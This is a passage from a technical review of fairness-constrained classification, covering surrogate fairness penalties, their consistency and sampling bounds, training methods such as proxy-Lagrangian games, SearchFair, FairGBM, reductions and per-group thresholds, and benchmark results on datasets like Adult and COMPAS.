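which sets a higher bar for people who are likely to belong to A. Now replace the error rate with cross-entropy and the decision with the score, which is the covariance penalty of Zafar and colleagues. The minimiser assigns each person the probability

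$$\sigma(f)=\eta-\lambda\,(q-\pi_A),$$

and therefore makes exactly the same decisions.

The linear surrogate is thus Fisher consistent, even though limiting it can leave the true gap unchanged. These results are compatible because Fisher consistency means only that minimizing the surrogate objective also minimizes the true objective at the same penalty weight. At that weight, even the minimizer of the true objective may have a large gap. Fisher consistency also assumes that the model can represent any scoring function, which a linear model cannot do.

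The penalty weight must also be small enough to keep $\eta-\lambda(q-\pi_A)$ between 0 and 1 for everyone. Otherwise the objective has no minimum, which is the runaway that Bendekgey and Sudderth analysed. In the four-type example, everyone in B's top type is qualified, so no positive weight meets this condition. If 1% of them were unqualified, the largest allowed weight would be 0.02. The true objective changes no decision until the weight reaches 0.88, when it selects the rejected type in B. In this example, the guarantee therefore covers only weights too small to change the gap.

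For general losses, Song and colleagues give conditions on the derivatives at a score of 0. The most important is that the prediction loss and the fairness term change at matching rates there, so that training balances the two as the true objective does. Their theorem also requires the combined objective to be strictly convex in the score, which rules out a hinge function as the fairness term because of its corner.

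The failure does occur; it isn't just a case the theorem leaves open. Members of the rejected type in B have a 1 in 17 chance of being qualified, and with a penalty weight of 0.9, minimising the true objective selects them. With cross-entropy and the hinge $\max(0,1+z)$, the best score above −1 gives an objective of 0.243, but a score of −2.77, where the hinge is flat, gives 0.224, so minimising the surrogate objective rejects them.

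Song and colleagues also bound how far the true objective can be from its lowest value when the surrogate is not fully minimized. In their main example, if the surrogate objective is within $d$ of its lowest value, the true objective is within $\sqrt{d/2}$ of its own. Getting the surrogate within 0.0002 therefore guarantees that the true objective is within 0.01, but getting it within 0.02 guarantees only 0.1.

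In a test on 150,000 consumer credit records, the true gap depended heavily on the penalty weight. The label was serious delinquency, and the groups were borrowers under 25 and everyone else. With a support vector machine and a linear fairness term, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.127 without a penalty to 0.0015 at a weight of 0.9, with almost no change in prediction loss, but it was 0.489 at a weight of 2. With logistic regression, the best weight was about 0.4. Song and colleagues found both weights by trying a range of values, not from the theory. The smallest gap is imprecise, since only about 217 delinquent borrowers were under 25 and the standard error is about 0.03.

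### From the training data to the population

Even a surrogate with no error reproduces only the gap in the sample. Yao and colleagues point out that the surrogate gap differs from the population gap by at most the surrogate error plus the sampling error of the true gap. They bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. At 95% confidence, their bound on the sampling error is about $1.36/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of people.

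That is too small, because each selection rate is an average over one group only. Applying the inequality to the difference of two group averages gives

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}}.$$

For the Adult training data, the limit is 0.018 instead of 0.008. For Bank Marketing, where one age group has only 1,978 people, it is 0.031 instead of 0.007. With two equal groups and selection rates of one half, the measured gap would differ from the population gap by more than the smaller limit about 17% of the time, not 5%.

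Even the corrected limit applies only to a model that the engineer fixed before looking at the data. Training picks a model whose gap looks small on the sample, so the training gap tends to understate the true gap. Kim and colleagues' proof accounts for this by bounding the error for all models in the class at once. The sampling terms in that bound alone add up to 0.36 for the Adult training data, before any allowance for the model's flexibility. Bringing them down to 0.05 would take about 1.7 million people in total, split equally between two groups.

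The limit is much tighter on data not used in training, because the model is fixed before its gap is measured. For the 6,513 people in the test portion of Adult that Khatti and colleagues use, the 95% limit is about 0.036, so a measured demographic parity gap of 0.02 is compatible with a population gap of up to 0.056. Pushing the training gap well below the 95% limit mostly fits chance variation in the sample, which Yao and colleagues compare to overfitting.

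## Training methods that check the true gap

The true gap has no useful gradient, but one pass through the data is enough to compute it. A training method can use a surrogate's gradient for each step and the true gap to set the weight on the surrogate. Other methods need no surrogate for the gap because they reweight the training examples, search over the decisions directly, or adjust the thresholds after training.

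### Raising the penalty weight

The simplest method is a sweep. Bendekgey and Sudderth train a model without a penalty, then retrain it with increasing values of λ until the true gap is within the tolerance, so they do not need to monitor the surrogate gap.

Raising λ can only lower the surrogate gap, provided that training finds the best model each time. Let $L_1$ and $\Delta_1$ be the loss and surrogate gap of the best model at $\lambda_1$, and $L_2$ and $\Delta_2$ those of the best model at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

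$$L_1+\lambda_1\Delta_1\le L_2+\lambda_1\Delta_2, \qquad L_2+\lambda_2\Delta_2\le L_1+\lambda_2\Delta_1.$$

Adding the two lines gives $\Delta_2\le\Delta_1$. This argument does not apply to the true gap, which can rise as the penalty grows. In Khatti and colleagues' experiments on the Law School dataset, a heavier penalty did not always produce a smaller disparity. They attribute this to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve as the penalty grows.

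A sweep can also fail to reach the tolerance, for example when the surrogate is unbounded and the objective has no minimum once λ exceeds some value. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of constraints. Trying ten values of λ for each constraint takes a manageable ten runs with one constraint, but 10,000 with four.

The engineer should choose λ on data that the model was not trained on. Even then, the smallest of many noisy gap measurements tends to understate the true gap, so the engineer needs a third dataset to measure the final model's gap.

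### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues replace the sweep with a binary search called SearchFair. The algorithm trains one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, and checks that their true gaps have opposite signs. It then trains a model at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval where the models at the two ends have true gaps of opposite sign. After ten rounds the interval is about 0.001 wide, and the algorithm returns the end model whose true gap is closer to zero.

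The search relies on a theorem that the population gap changes continuously with λ, so if the gap is positive at one end of the search range and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between. The proof links λ to the model, the model to the scores, and the scores to the selection rates.

The first link requires an objective that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola in every direction. Adding the squared length of the weight vector achieves this for a linear model with a convex loss and surrogate. If the curvature is at least $m$ and the surrogate gap stays between $-B$ and $B$, the inequalities above can be sharpened to show that the best models at λ and λ′ are no further apart than

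$$\sqrt{\frac{2B\,|\lambda-\lambda'|}{m}}.$$

A small change in λ therefore changes the model and its scores only slightly, so the selection rates change continuously as long as almost nobody has a score of exactly 0.

The forty applicants violate that last condition. Suppose a model can score the four types of applicant separately, and the engineer uses the log-sigmoid difference with very weak regularisation. Among B's 17 rejected people, the one qualified person has weight $1+2\lambda$ and the sixteen unqualified people each have weight $1-2\lambda$. The model selects all 17 when $1+2\lambda$ exceeds $16(1-2\lambda)$, which happens when λ is above 15/34, or about 0.44. As λ rises past that value, the gap jumps from 0.25 to −0.60. The search converges to 0.44 and returns a model with a gap of 0.25. The jumps are much smaller in datasets with many distinct scores.

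Neural networks break the first condition because their objective is not convex, and a tiny change in λ can lead training to a very different model. Bendekgey and Sudderth cite this as a reason not to use the binary search. They add that the gaps at the two ends of the search range may not have opposite signs, in which case the search has no sign change to find. The algorithm also uses the training gap in place of the population gap, so a model with no gap on the training data can still have a gap of a few percentage points on new data.

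### Surrogate gradients and true violations

SearchFair trains a dozen models to find one weight, whereas the multiplier method adjusts λ within a single run. But if the multiplier method calculates the gap from decisions, the gap's gradient is zero and λ has no effect on the model. If it uses a surrogate, training satisfies the surrogate constraint instead of the real one. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter and colleagues point out that updating the model requires the gap's gradient, but updating λ requires only its value. They therefore use a surrogate, which they call a proxy, to update the model, and the gap calculated from true decisions to update λ.

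For a single limit $\varepsilon$ on the gap, the model's update lowers

$$\lambda_0\times\text{loss}+\lambda_1(\Delta_g-\varepsilon),$$

while the weights' update raises

$$\lambda_1(\hat\Delta_{DP}-\varepsilon),$$

with $\lambda_0+\lambda_1=1$. The ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_0$ corresponds to the ordinary penalty weight. Cotter and colleagues call this pair of objectives the proxy-Lagrangian and treat it as a game between two players, one choosing the model and the other the weights.

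For the forty applicants, a sigmoid of slope 1 gives a surrogate gap of 0.001. This is well within a tolerance of 0.05, so a multiplier that depends on the surrogate would stay at zero. The true gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.20, so $\lambda_1$ grows in the proxy version. With a learning rate of 1, a simple multiplicative update increases $\lambda_1/\lambda_0$ by 22% (a factor of $e^{0.2}$) at every step. The penalty then pushes up the scores of B's 17 rejected people until they cross the threshold.

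At that point the gap jumps to −0.60, the limit is no longer exceeded, and $\lambda_1$ shrinks until the loss pulls the 17 back down. Training can go back and forth like this forever, since neither model is a resting point. The method resolves this by keeping models from many stages of training and choosing among them at random. Using the first model with probability 12/17 and the second with probability 5/17 gives an average gap of

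$$\tfrac{12}{17}\times0.25-\tfrac{5}{17}\times0.60=0.$$

This amounts to drawing lots among the 17. If the employer draws separately for each applicant, the gap in one round of hiring still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

Mixtures also solve the problem of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below one half, where no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. For an even mixture of *x* = 0 and *x* = π/2, the average sine and average cosine are both one half, whereas the best single value of *x* has a cosine of 0.87.

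A mixture of a hundred neural networks would be awkward to deploy, so Cotter and colleagues use fewer of them. They compute the loss and true constraint violations of every saved model, then solve a linear program for the mixture probabilities that give the lowest average loss within the limits. With $m$ constraints, the solution needs at most $m+1$ models.

The theorem guarantees that the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints on average, but it compares the mixture's loss only with that of models that satisfy the surrogate constraints. Its bounds are useful only if a model exists that satisfies the surrogate constraints with some margin. No such model exists when hinge surrogates are used to keep the absolute gap within a small tolerance, because the hinge bounds on the gap and on its negative cannot both be below that tolerance. The method may still work in that case, but without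 the guarantee. The proof also assumes convex objectives or an ideal optimiser, whereas in practice engineers use gradient descent.

Cotter and colleagues tested equal opportunity with linear models on Adult. They required the true positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without constraints.

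| Training method | Error rate | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for the model, decisions for the weights | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the hinge for both updates overcorrected and raised the error rate. Using true decisions for the weights brought both groups almost to the limit without measurably reducing accuracy. The last mixture, of three models, met every limit on the training data. It missed two slightly on the test data, but sampling error could explain both misses. The test data contain roughly 600 high-earning women, so the standard error of their true positive rate could be as high as two percentage points.

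### Separate data for the weights

Such misses are systematic because training fits both the model and the constraint weights to the same people. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the data in two, using one half to update the model and the other to measure violations when updating the weights.

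The weights are only a few numbers, so they have little capacity to overfit the second half. In the theoretical versions of the algorithm, the bound on the difference between violations on that half and in the population depends on the size of the half and the number of constraints, not on the size of the model.

The experiments used a simpler algorithm without that proof. In the table, the violation is how far the worst constraint misses its limit on test data, averaged over 100 runs.

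| Dataset | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | none | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |
| Google business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |

On three of the four datasets, separating the data reduced violations but raised the error rate, as expected when the model learns from half as many people. The networks for Adult and COMPAS were deliberately oversized so that they would overfit, which exaggerates the benefit for a model of sensible size.

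### Balanced surrogates and boosted trees

Training methods can also use the true gap to correct the surrogate. Yao and colleagues propose the Balanced Surrogate algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the surrogate during training to reduce the surrogate error.

The simplest adjustment of this kind multiplies one group's surrogate rate by a factor that makes the surrogate gap equal the true gap. For the forty applicants and a sigmoid of slope 1, the surrogate rates are both 0.32, so B's rate needs a factor of 0.22 to produce a gap of 0.25. Training has to recalculate the factor as the scores change. Even when the surrogate gap is correct, its gradient may not be useful, because the factor also shrinks the influence of B's rejected people, whose scores have to rise if the employer wants to close the gap without rejecting anyone in A.

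*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) applies the proxy-Lagrangian idea to gradient-boosted trees, a standard choice for tabular data. Boosting builds a model as a sum of small decision trees, where each new tree approximates the direction in which every person's score should move to lower the objective. The true gap depends on a step function, which contributes nothing to that direction, so a penalty on the true gap would not affect the trees.

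With a surrogate $g$, the derivative of the objective with respect to the score of a person in A, multiplied by $N$, is

$$\sigma(f)-y+\frac{\lambda}{p_A}\,g'(f),$$

where $p_A$ is A's share of the data. For B the last term has a minus sign and $p_B$. For B's 17 rejected applicants, the loss term averages 0.14 and a sigmoid of slope 1 contributes −0.32λ, so the next tree raises their scores once λ passes 0.44. After adding each tree, FairGBM updates the multipliers from the actual error rates.

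### Hard constraints

All these methods convert the limit on the gap into a penalty weight. Khatti and colleagues instead keep the limit as a constraint and use sequential quadratic programming, which solves a small approximate problem at each step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $c$ the amount by which the surrogate exceeds its limit, $a$ the gradient of $c$, and $H$ a matrix that sets the scale of the step. The step $d$ solves

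$$\min_d\; g^\top d+\tfrac12 d^\top H d\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+a^\top d\le 0.$$

If the ordinary step $-H^{-1}g$ satisfies the constraint, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise the solution is

$$d=-H^{-1}(g+\lambda a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{c-a^\top H^{-1}g}{a^\top H^{-1}a}.$$

This is a penalised step whose weight the algorithm recalculates each time, so that the constraint would hold exactly if the surrogate were a straight line. Because the surrogate is curved, the estimate can be far off where a steep surrogate is nearly flat. With slope 5, the surrogate gap of the forty applicants is 0.249 and changes so slowly with the model's constant that the formula gives an increase of about 90 in the constant. The algorithm therefore uses a learning rate to shorten its steps.

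Khatti and colleagues apply the constraint to the surrogate and check the true decisions only afterwards, so their method depends on the steep surrogates described earlier.

In their comparison, models trained with constraints met the required ratio with little loss of accuracy, while the penalised models needed tuning and lost more accuracy. The two approaches were not compared on the same measure, because the penalty was on the square of the difference in selection rates and the constraint was on their ratio. They concede that constraints make each run slightly slower but argue that needing less tuning makes up for it. Their published run times are averages over both approaches, so readers cannot tell how much slower the constraints were.

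Imposing several constraints at once can leave little room for a useful model. On the Adult dataset, accuracy was 81.4% with a required selection ratio of 0.8 and 84.6% with the equal impact limit. With both constraints it fell to 75.7%, almost the same accuracy as rejecting everybody.

### Noise in small batches

Training usually estimates the gap from a small random batch. When selection rates are near one half, the measured demographic parity gap has a standard deviation of 0.125 with 32 people from each group, and the measured equal opportunity gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 with eight qualified people from each group. Both are well above a tolerance of 0.05. How much this noise harms training depends on the form of the penalty.

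Batch noise affects a signed penalty least, because errors in opposite directions cancel over many steps. Bendekgey and Sudderth write the surrogate gap as a sum over people, each weighted by their group's share of the whole dataset instead of the batch. The batch then gives an unbiased estimate even if it contains nobody from one group. About 2% of random batches of 100 from the Adult training data contain no high-earning women, and the equal opportunity gap computed within such a batch is undefined. The weighted estimate is noisier, however. With 64 people from two equally common groups and rates of one half, its standard deviation is 0.18 instead of 0.125, because the number of people from each group also varies.

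The gradient of an absolute penalty depends on the sign of the measured gap. If the true gap is 0.05 and the batch estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125, the estimate has the wrong sign about 34% of the time, and those steps widen the gap.

A squared penalty is biased. For any noisy estimate,

$$E[\text{estimate}^2]=\text{gap}^2+\text{variance}.$$

With 32 people per group, a model with no true gap has an average measured squared gap of 0.0156, equivalent to a gap of 0.125. With eight qualified people per group, the average is 0.0625, equivalent to a gap of 0.25. This extra term, the variance of the measured gap, also affects the gradient. For a smooth surrogate, the variance falls when people in the same group have similar surrogate values, so the penalty pushes the model toward treating everyone alike, whether or not they are qualified.

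Stratified batches contain a fixed number of people from each group, which prevents empty groups and removes the noise from varying group sizes. Khatti and colleagues prove that these batches also give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the surrogate gap. But the penalty they use is the square of this gap, and its gradient is twice the gap times the gap's gradient. If both factors are estimated from the same batch, their errors are correlated and the product is biased, even if the batch is stratified. Estimating the gap on one batch and its gradient on another, independent batch removes the bias.

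For equal opportunity, each batch must also contain fixed numbers of qualified people. With 32 high-earning women in every batch, training would use each of the 963 in the Adult data about once every 30 steps, which makes it easier to overfit to them. Stratifying also changes the prediction loss. Women are a third of the Adult data, so in batches with equal numbers of men and women, each woman counts about 1.5 times as much in the loss as she would without stratifying, unless the engineer corrects the weights.

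Stratification also leaves the standard deviation at 0.125. Larger batches or a running average of the gap reduce it. The engineer can periodically measure the true gap on the full dataset, which requires no gradients.

### Reduction to weighted classification

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid a separate surrogate for the gap. Their starting point is that the error rate and the gap both count decisions, so the sum

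$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\times\text{gap}$$

is itself a weighted error rate. Selecting a person in A adds $\lambda/N_A$ to the penalty, and selecting a person in B subtracts $\lambda/N_B$. Combining these amounts with the cost of a mistake, $1/N$, gives the same weights as the log-sigmoid difference.

For the forty applicants, some of these weights become negative once λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 0.6, an unqualified person in B has a weight of −0.2. A negative penalty for selecting someone is the same as a positive penalty for rejecting them, so the method changes that person's label to "qualified" and uses a weight of 0.2.

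Each round of training fits a classifier with a standard learning algorithm that accepts weights, then adjusts λ according to how far the classifier's actual decisions violate the constraint. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. For the four types of applicant, at λ = 0.44, selecting B's rejected type is as good as rejecting it, and mixing the two with the probabilities above closes the gap that SearchFair could not close.

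The learning algorithm still uses a surrogate, because minimising even an ordinary error rate exactly is intractable. Bendekgey and Sudderth explain that Agarwal and colleagues replace the whole weighted error with a hinge or logistic loss. The gap and the error share one approximation, so any distortion affects both.

Many organisations will not accept a classifier that may treat the same person differently on two occasions. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a grid of λ values and kept the best single classifier. Cotter and colleagues note in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that this classifier generally did as well as the mixture on test data, but that the grid becomes impractical as the number of constraints grows.

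### Exact optimisation

For small problems, a solver can work with the decisions themselves. Mixed-integer optimisation gives each person a variable $z_i$ that must be 0 or 1 and links it to the score with

$$-M(1-z_i)\;\le\; f_\theta(x_i)\;\le\; M z_i,$$

where $M$ is larger than any score. If $z_i$ is 1, the score cannot be negative, and if $z_i$ is 0, it cannot be positive. The gap is the average of $z_i$ in A minus the average in B, which is linear, so the solver can limit it directly.

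The problem is hard because there are so many possible sets of decisions. Forty people have $2^{40}$, about a trillion. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They let some $z_i$ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the loss, and they discard every combination whose bound is higher than the loss of a solution they already have.

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) show in *Fair and Accurate Regression* why the big-$M$ relaxation gives weak lower bounds for fairness constraints. If $M$ is large, setting every $z_i$ to one half satisfies all the inequalities whatever the scores are. The fractional gap is then zero, so the lower bound is the same as if there were no fairness constraint. They obtain stronger bounds by treating each person's loss and decision variables together, and for large datasets they use a faster method that improves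 a given solution one coefficient at a time. They study regression, where the gap is measured at many thresholds, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one threshold and no loss function. They also cite exact methods for fair decision trees and support vector machines.

If a person's score is exactly 0, $z_i$ can take either value. Deza and colleagues note that this ambiguity is unavoidable. A solver could give all 17 rejected people in B a score of 0 and count five of them as selected. This closes the gap in the solver's solution, but a classifier that requires a score above 0 selects none of them. Requiring selected people to score above 0 by a small margin prevents this.

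### Separate thresholds for each group

Post-processing leaves the model alone and gives each group its own threshold. Under certain assumptions, nothing is more accurate. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a person is qualified, given both their features and their group, and let $t$ be the price of a unit of gap. For someone in A, selection costs $1-\eta+t/p_A$ on average, and rejection costs $\eta$. Selection is cheaper when

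$$\eta>\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_A}\;\text{ in A},\qquad \eta>\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_B}\;\text{ in B}.$$

The best classifier for a given limit on the demographic parity gap uses the smallest $t$ that satisfies the limit. Suppose the two large normal groups, A with a selection rate of 0.40 and B with 0.15, are the same size and their scores are the true log-odds. Probability thresholds of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B then select 26% of each group. For equal opportunity, the same argument gives thresholds of $1/(2-t/P_A)$ for A and $1/(2+t/P_B)$ for B, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of the whole population who are qualified members of A and B.

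FairBayes, by Zeng and colleagues, follows this approach. It fits models without a fairness penalty, then finds $t$ by binary search on the true gap in the training data. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that the gap can only fall as $t$ rises, so the search is quick. A company that later needs a stricter limit can repeat the search without retraining.

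The optimality result assumes that the model's probabilities are correct and that no large number of people share the same probability. When many do, as with the 17 rejected applicants in B, the method has to choose among them at random. Real models only estimate the probabilities, and a model with limited capacity may have used it on distinctions that matter little once the thresholds move. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing cannot always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds, and suspect the same is true of other fairness standards.

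The legal objection is that the classifier needs each person's group when it makes a decision and may treat two people with identical features differently. Bendekgey and Sudderth note that such disparate treatment is illegal in some domains. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer of the forty applicants therefore could not lower the cutoff for B if the groups were men and women and the score counted as a test.

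Guessing the group from other features avoids recording it, but Bendekgey and Sudderth see little moral difference, and the guess is often too inaccurate to close a large gap. The objection also applies beyond thresholds. Song and colleagues derive the most accurate group-blind classifier under a penalty on the covariance between group and decision, and it sets a higher bar for people who probably belong to group A. A model trained with a penalty can learn to do the same through proxies such as occupation. The law may distinguish between using group membership in training and using it in a decision, but the effects on applicants can be similar.

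### Training through the thresholds

Post-processing usually starts from a model trained without accounting for the thresholds that will later be applied. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, accounts for those thresholds during training.

The method builds on a formula for the accuracy regained when the limit on the gap is relaxed. The classifier with no gap rejects some people in A whose probability $\eta$ is above one half and selects some in B whose probability is below it. Relaxing the limit reverses some of these decisions, and each reversal adds $|2\eta-1|$ to the expected number of correct decisions, which is 0.02 for a probability of 0.51 and 0.18 for a probability of 0.59. The method therefore moves scores between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one towards the fairest one. A second term in the objective preserves prediction accuracy.

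That term matters because the formula measures only the gain from relaxing the limit. Rejecting a person with a probability of 0.59 is a mistake 59% of the time, compared with 51% for a person at 0.51, so concentrating people near the fairest threshold can also make the zero-gap classifier less accurate.

The fairest threshold depends on everyone's scores, so training has to know how it moves when a score changes. Sakata and Fukuchi replace the step function with a smooth one and call the resulting gap $\phi(Z,t)$, where $Z$ is the list of all scores. The threshold parameter $t$ keeps $\phi$ at zero. If a change in the scores raises $\phi$, $t$ must change enough to cancel the rise, which gives

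$$\nabla_Z t=-\frac{\nabla_Z\phi}{\partial\phi/\partial t}.$$

For example, suppose A has 100 members and the smooth function is a sigmoid of slope 5. Raising the score of a member exactly at A's threshold by 0.1 raises $\phi$ by about 0.00125. If $\phi$ falls by 0.8 for each unit of $t$, then $t$ has to rise by about 0.0016 to bring $\phi$ back to its earlier value. The method uses the surrogate only to compute these gradients. After training, it sets the final thresholds by counting decisions, as FairBayes does, so surrogate error can make the scores less useful but cannot distort the measured gap.

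On Adult, this method scored 0.801 and FairBayes scored 0.785 on a summary of accuracy and gap over ten settings, where higher is better. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was much larger on CelebA, where the scores were 0.820 and 0.726. The method covers two groups and yes-or-no labels, does not yet handle equalized odds, and still needs each person's group when making a decision.

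## What comparative experiments have found

Theory bounds the difference between the true gap and a surrogate gap, but only an experiment can show which method leaves the smaller gap in a real model. In a good comparison, researchers train the same model on the same data with each method, measure the gap on people who were not in the training data, and repeat the procedure to see how much the result varies by chance.

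### Early comparisons of surrogates

In the first comparison on deep networks, published in 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a 50-layer network to predict whether the person in a CelebA photograph is smiling, with sex as the protected attribute, and BERT, a language model, to predict whether a Yelp review gave at least four stars. They inferred each reviewer's gender from the first name. Reviews whose names didn't clearly indicate gender counted towards the prediction loss but not the penalty. For each surrogate they tried 21 penalty weights on the photographs and seven on the reviews, then plotted the true gap against accuracy on test data.

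On CelebA, the linear surrogate's average log-likelihood was about 1,000 times worse than its competitors'. It did less damage on the Yelp reviews and on Faces of the World, a smaller set of photographs, where the networks were pretrained on other data. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pretraining keeps a network from learning a feature that serves only to reduce the penalty. On Faces of the World they also ran SearchFair, using a kernel model instead of a deep network because SearchFair requires a convex problem. It closed the gap on the training data but lost a lot of accuracy, and a gap remained on the test data.

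The CelebA and Yelp experiments used only one train-test split and had no error bars because they took so much computation, which Bendekgey and Sudderth put at 240 hours of GPU time for CelebA and 290 for Yelp. They argue that the smoothness of their curves shows that chance matters little, since neighbouring points come from separate training runs. That is reasonable for the randomness of training, but it does not cover the choice of test photographs, which all the points share. With 19,962 test photographs and groups of similar size, the standard error of a gap is up to 0.007.

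In 2023, Yao and colleagues reported standard deviations for linear classifiers on three tabular datasets. The sigmoid with a tuned slope had the smallest average gap of the surrogates on each dataset, and the linear surrogate's gap was 1.3 to 2.6 times as large. The table also gives the gaps for the other two unbounded surrogates and the accuracies.

| Measure on test data | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
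|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, log-sigmoid | 0.052 ± 0.025 | 0.043 ± 0.038 | 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Gap, hinge | 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.035 ± 0.037 | 0.033 ± 0.021 |
| Accuracy, no constraint | 0.838 ± 0.009 | 0.910 ± 0.004 | 0.666 ± 0.020 |
| Accuracy, linear | 0.810 ± 0.031 | 0.892 ± 0.005 | 0.636 ± 0.009 |
| Accuracy, log-sigmoid | 0.808 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.007 | 0.629 ± 0.012 |
| Accuracy, hinge | 0.808 ± 0.018 | 0.891 ± 0.005 | 0.625 ± 0.009 |
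| Accuracy, sigmoid with chosen slope | 0.805 ± 0.013 | 0.889 ± 0.003 | 0.627 ± 0.010 |

The sigmoid's advantage is clearest on Adult and almost disappears on COMPAS, where the hinge (0.033) did as well as the sigmoid with slope 1 (0.034). The comparison is harder to interpret because the surrogates also differ in accuracy. On Bank Marketing, the fairer the model a surrogate produced, the less accurate it was. The same pattern would appear if all the surrogates followed the same trade-off and the experiment had stopped each at a different point, so the results don't show whether a surrogate is better or its penalty was just heavier. About 11% of clients in that dataset sign up, so a model that predicts that no one will is right about 89% of the time, which is almost as accurate as these models.

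Yao and colleagues also tested their Balanced Surrogate algorithm, which rescales one group's surrogate rate during training. On every dataset, it either lowered the average gap of the unbounded surrogates, by at most 0.011, or left it unchanged. On Adult, it raised the average gap of the two sigmoids by 0.004 and 0.008. All of these changes are smaller than the standard deviation of the unadjusted method. They also claim that the algorithm produced smaller gaps than two methods that reweight the training examples on Bank Marketing and COMPAS, but beat only one of them on Adult.

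### How much a result varies between runs

With a standard deviation of 0.025 around an average gap of 0.05, an engineer can learn little from a single training run about which method is better. If the results are roughly normal and independent, one run with the linear surrogate on Adult has about an 8% chance of a smaller gap than one run with the chosen-slope sigmoid, although its average gap is twice as large. Against the same sigmoid on Adult, the chance is about 21% for the hinge and 39% for the sigmoid with slope 1. On COMPAS, the linear surrogate has a 38% chance of a smaller gap than the chosen-slope sigmoid.

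Averages over many runs are more reliable than single runs. With ten runs of each method, the difference of 0.022 between the hinge and the chosen-slope sigmoid on Adult would be about 2.6 standard errors. The ranking of the averages could therefore be real but of little use to someone who trains and deploys a single model.

The test data explain only part of the variation. The test set, a quarter of Adult, has about 12,200 people, so the standard error of the gap is at most 0.010, well below most of the standard deviations for the unbounded surrogates. The rest of the variation comes from the training data and the hyperparameter search. Yao and colleagues note that Friedler and colleagues (2019) and Ganesh and colleagues (2023) found the same instability. In neural networks, Ganesh and colleagues traced most of the instability to the order of the training examples, which affects small groups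 most.

Comparisons between methods are less noisy when the runs are paired, so that every method gets the same split and the same test people in each repetition. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) shows how much this helps. Across three random seeds, the equal opportunity gap of its logistic regression on Adult had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points without a fairness limit and 4.4 with one. The change within each seed averaged 20.3 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.1. Most of the variation came from women, whose true positive rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with 0.6 for men. The test data contain only about 330 high-earning women, so their rate varies considerably between splits, but it shifts similarly for the models with and without the limit.

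### Larger benchmarks

The *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared training-time methods, including a penalty on the difference in average probabilities, HSIC and adversarial training, under the same conditions. It covered 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 hours of GPU time. HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. HSIC compares whole distributions of scores, so this result agrees with the evidence that matching averages is too weak. Han, Chi and colleagues also found that "not all widely used fairness datasets stably exhibit fairness issues" (quoted in Kliachkin and colleagues). When a dataset's gap varies between runs, a method can seem to have removed a gap that would have been small in the next run anyway.

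A 2025 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues tests how well recent algorithms for constrained training work on US census data. In the main experiment, a small neural network predicts whether a person in Oklahoma earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the constraint limits the difference in average prediction loss between white and non-white people. The loss is smooth enough for gradient descent, but it is an indirect surrogate, since two groups can have equal average losses and very different selection rates.

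Each method was run ten times. In the table, the parity measure is the average distance between each group's selection rate and the mean of the two rates, which is half the demographic parity gap. The odds measure does the same for true and false positive rates and averages the two results.

| Method | Parity measure | Odds measure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
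| Penalty on the accuracy difference | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |

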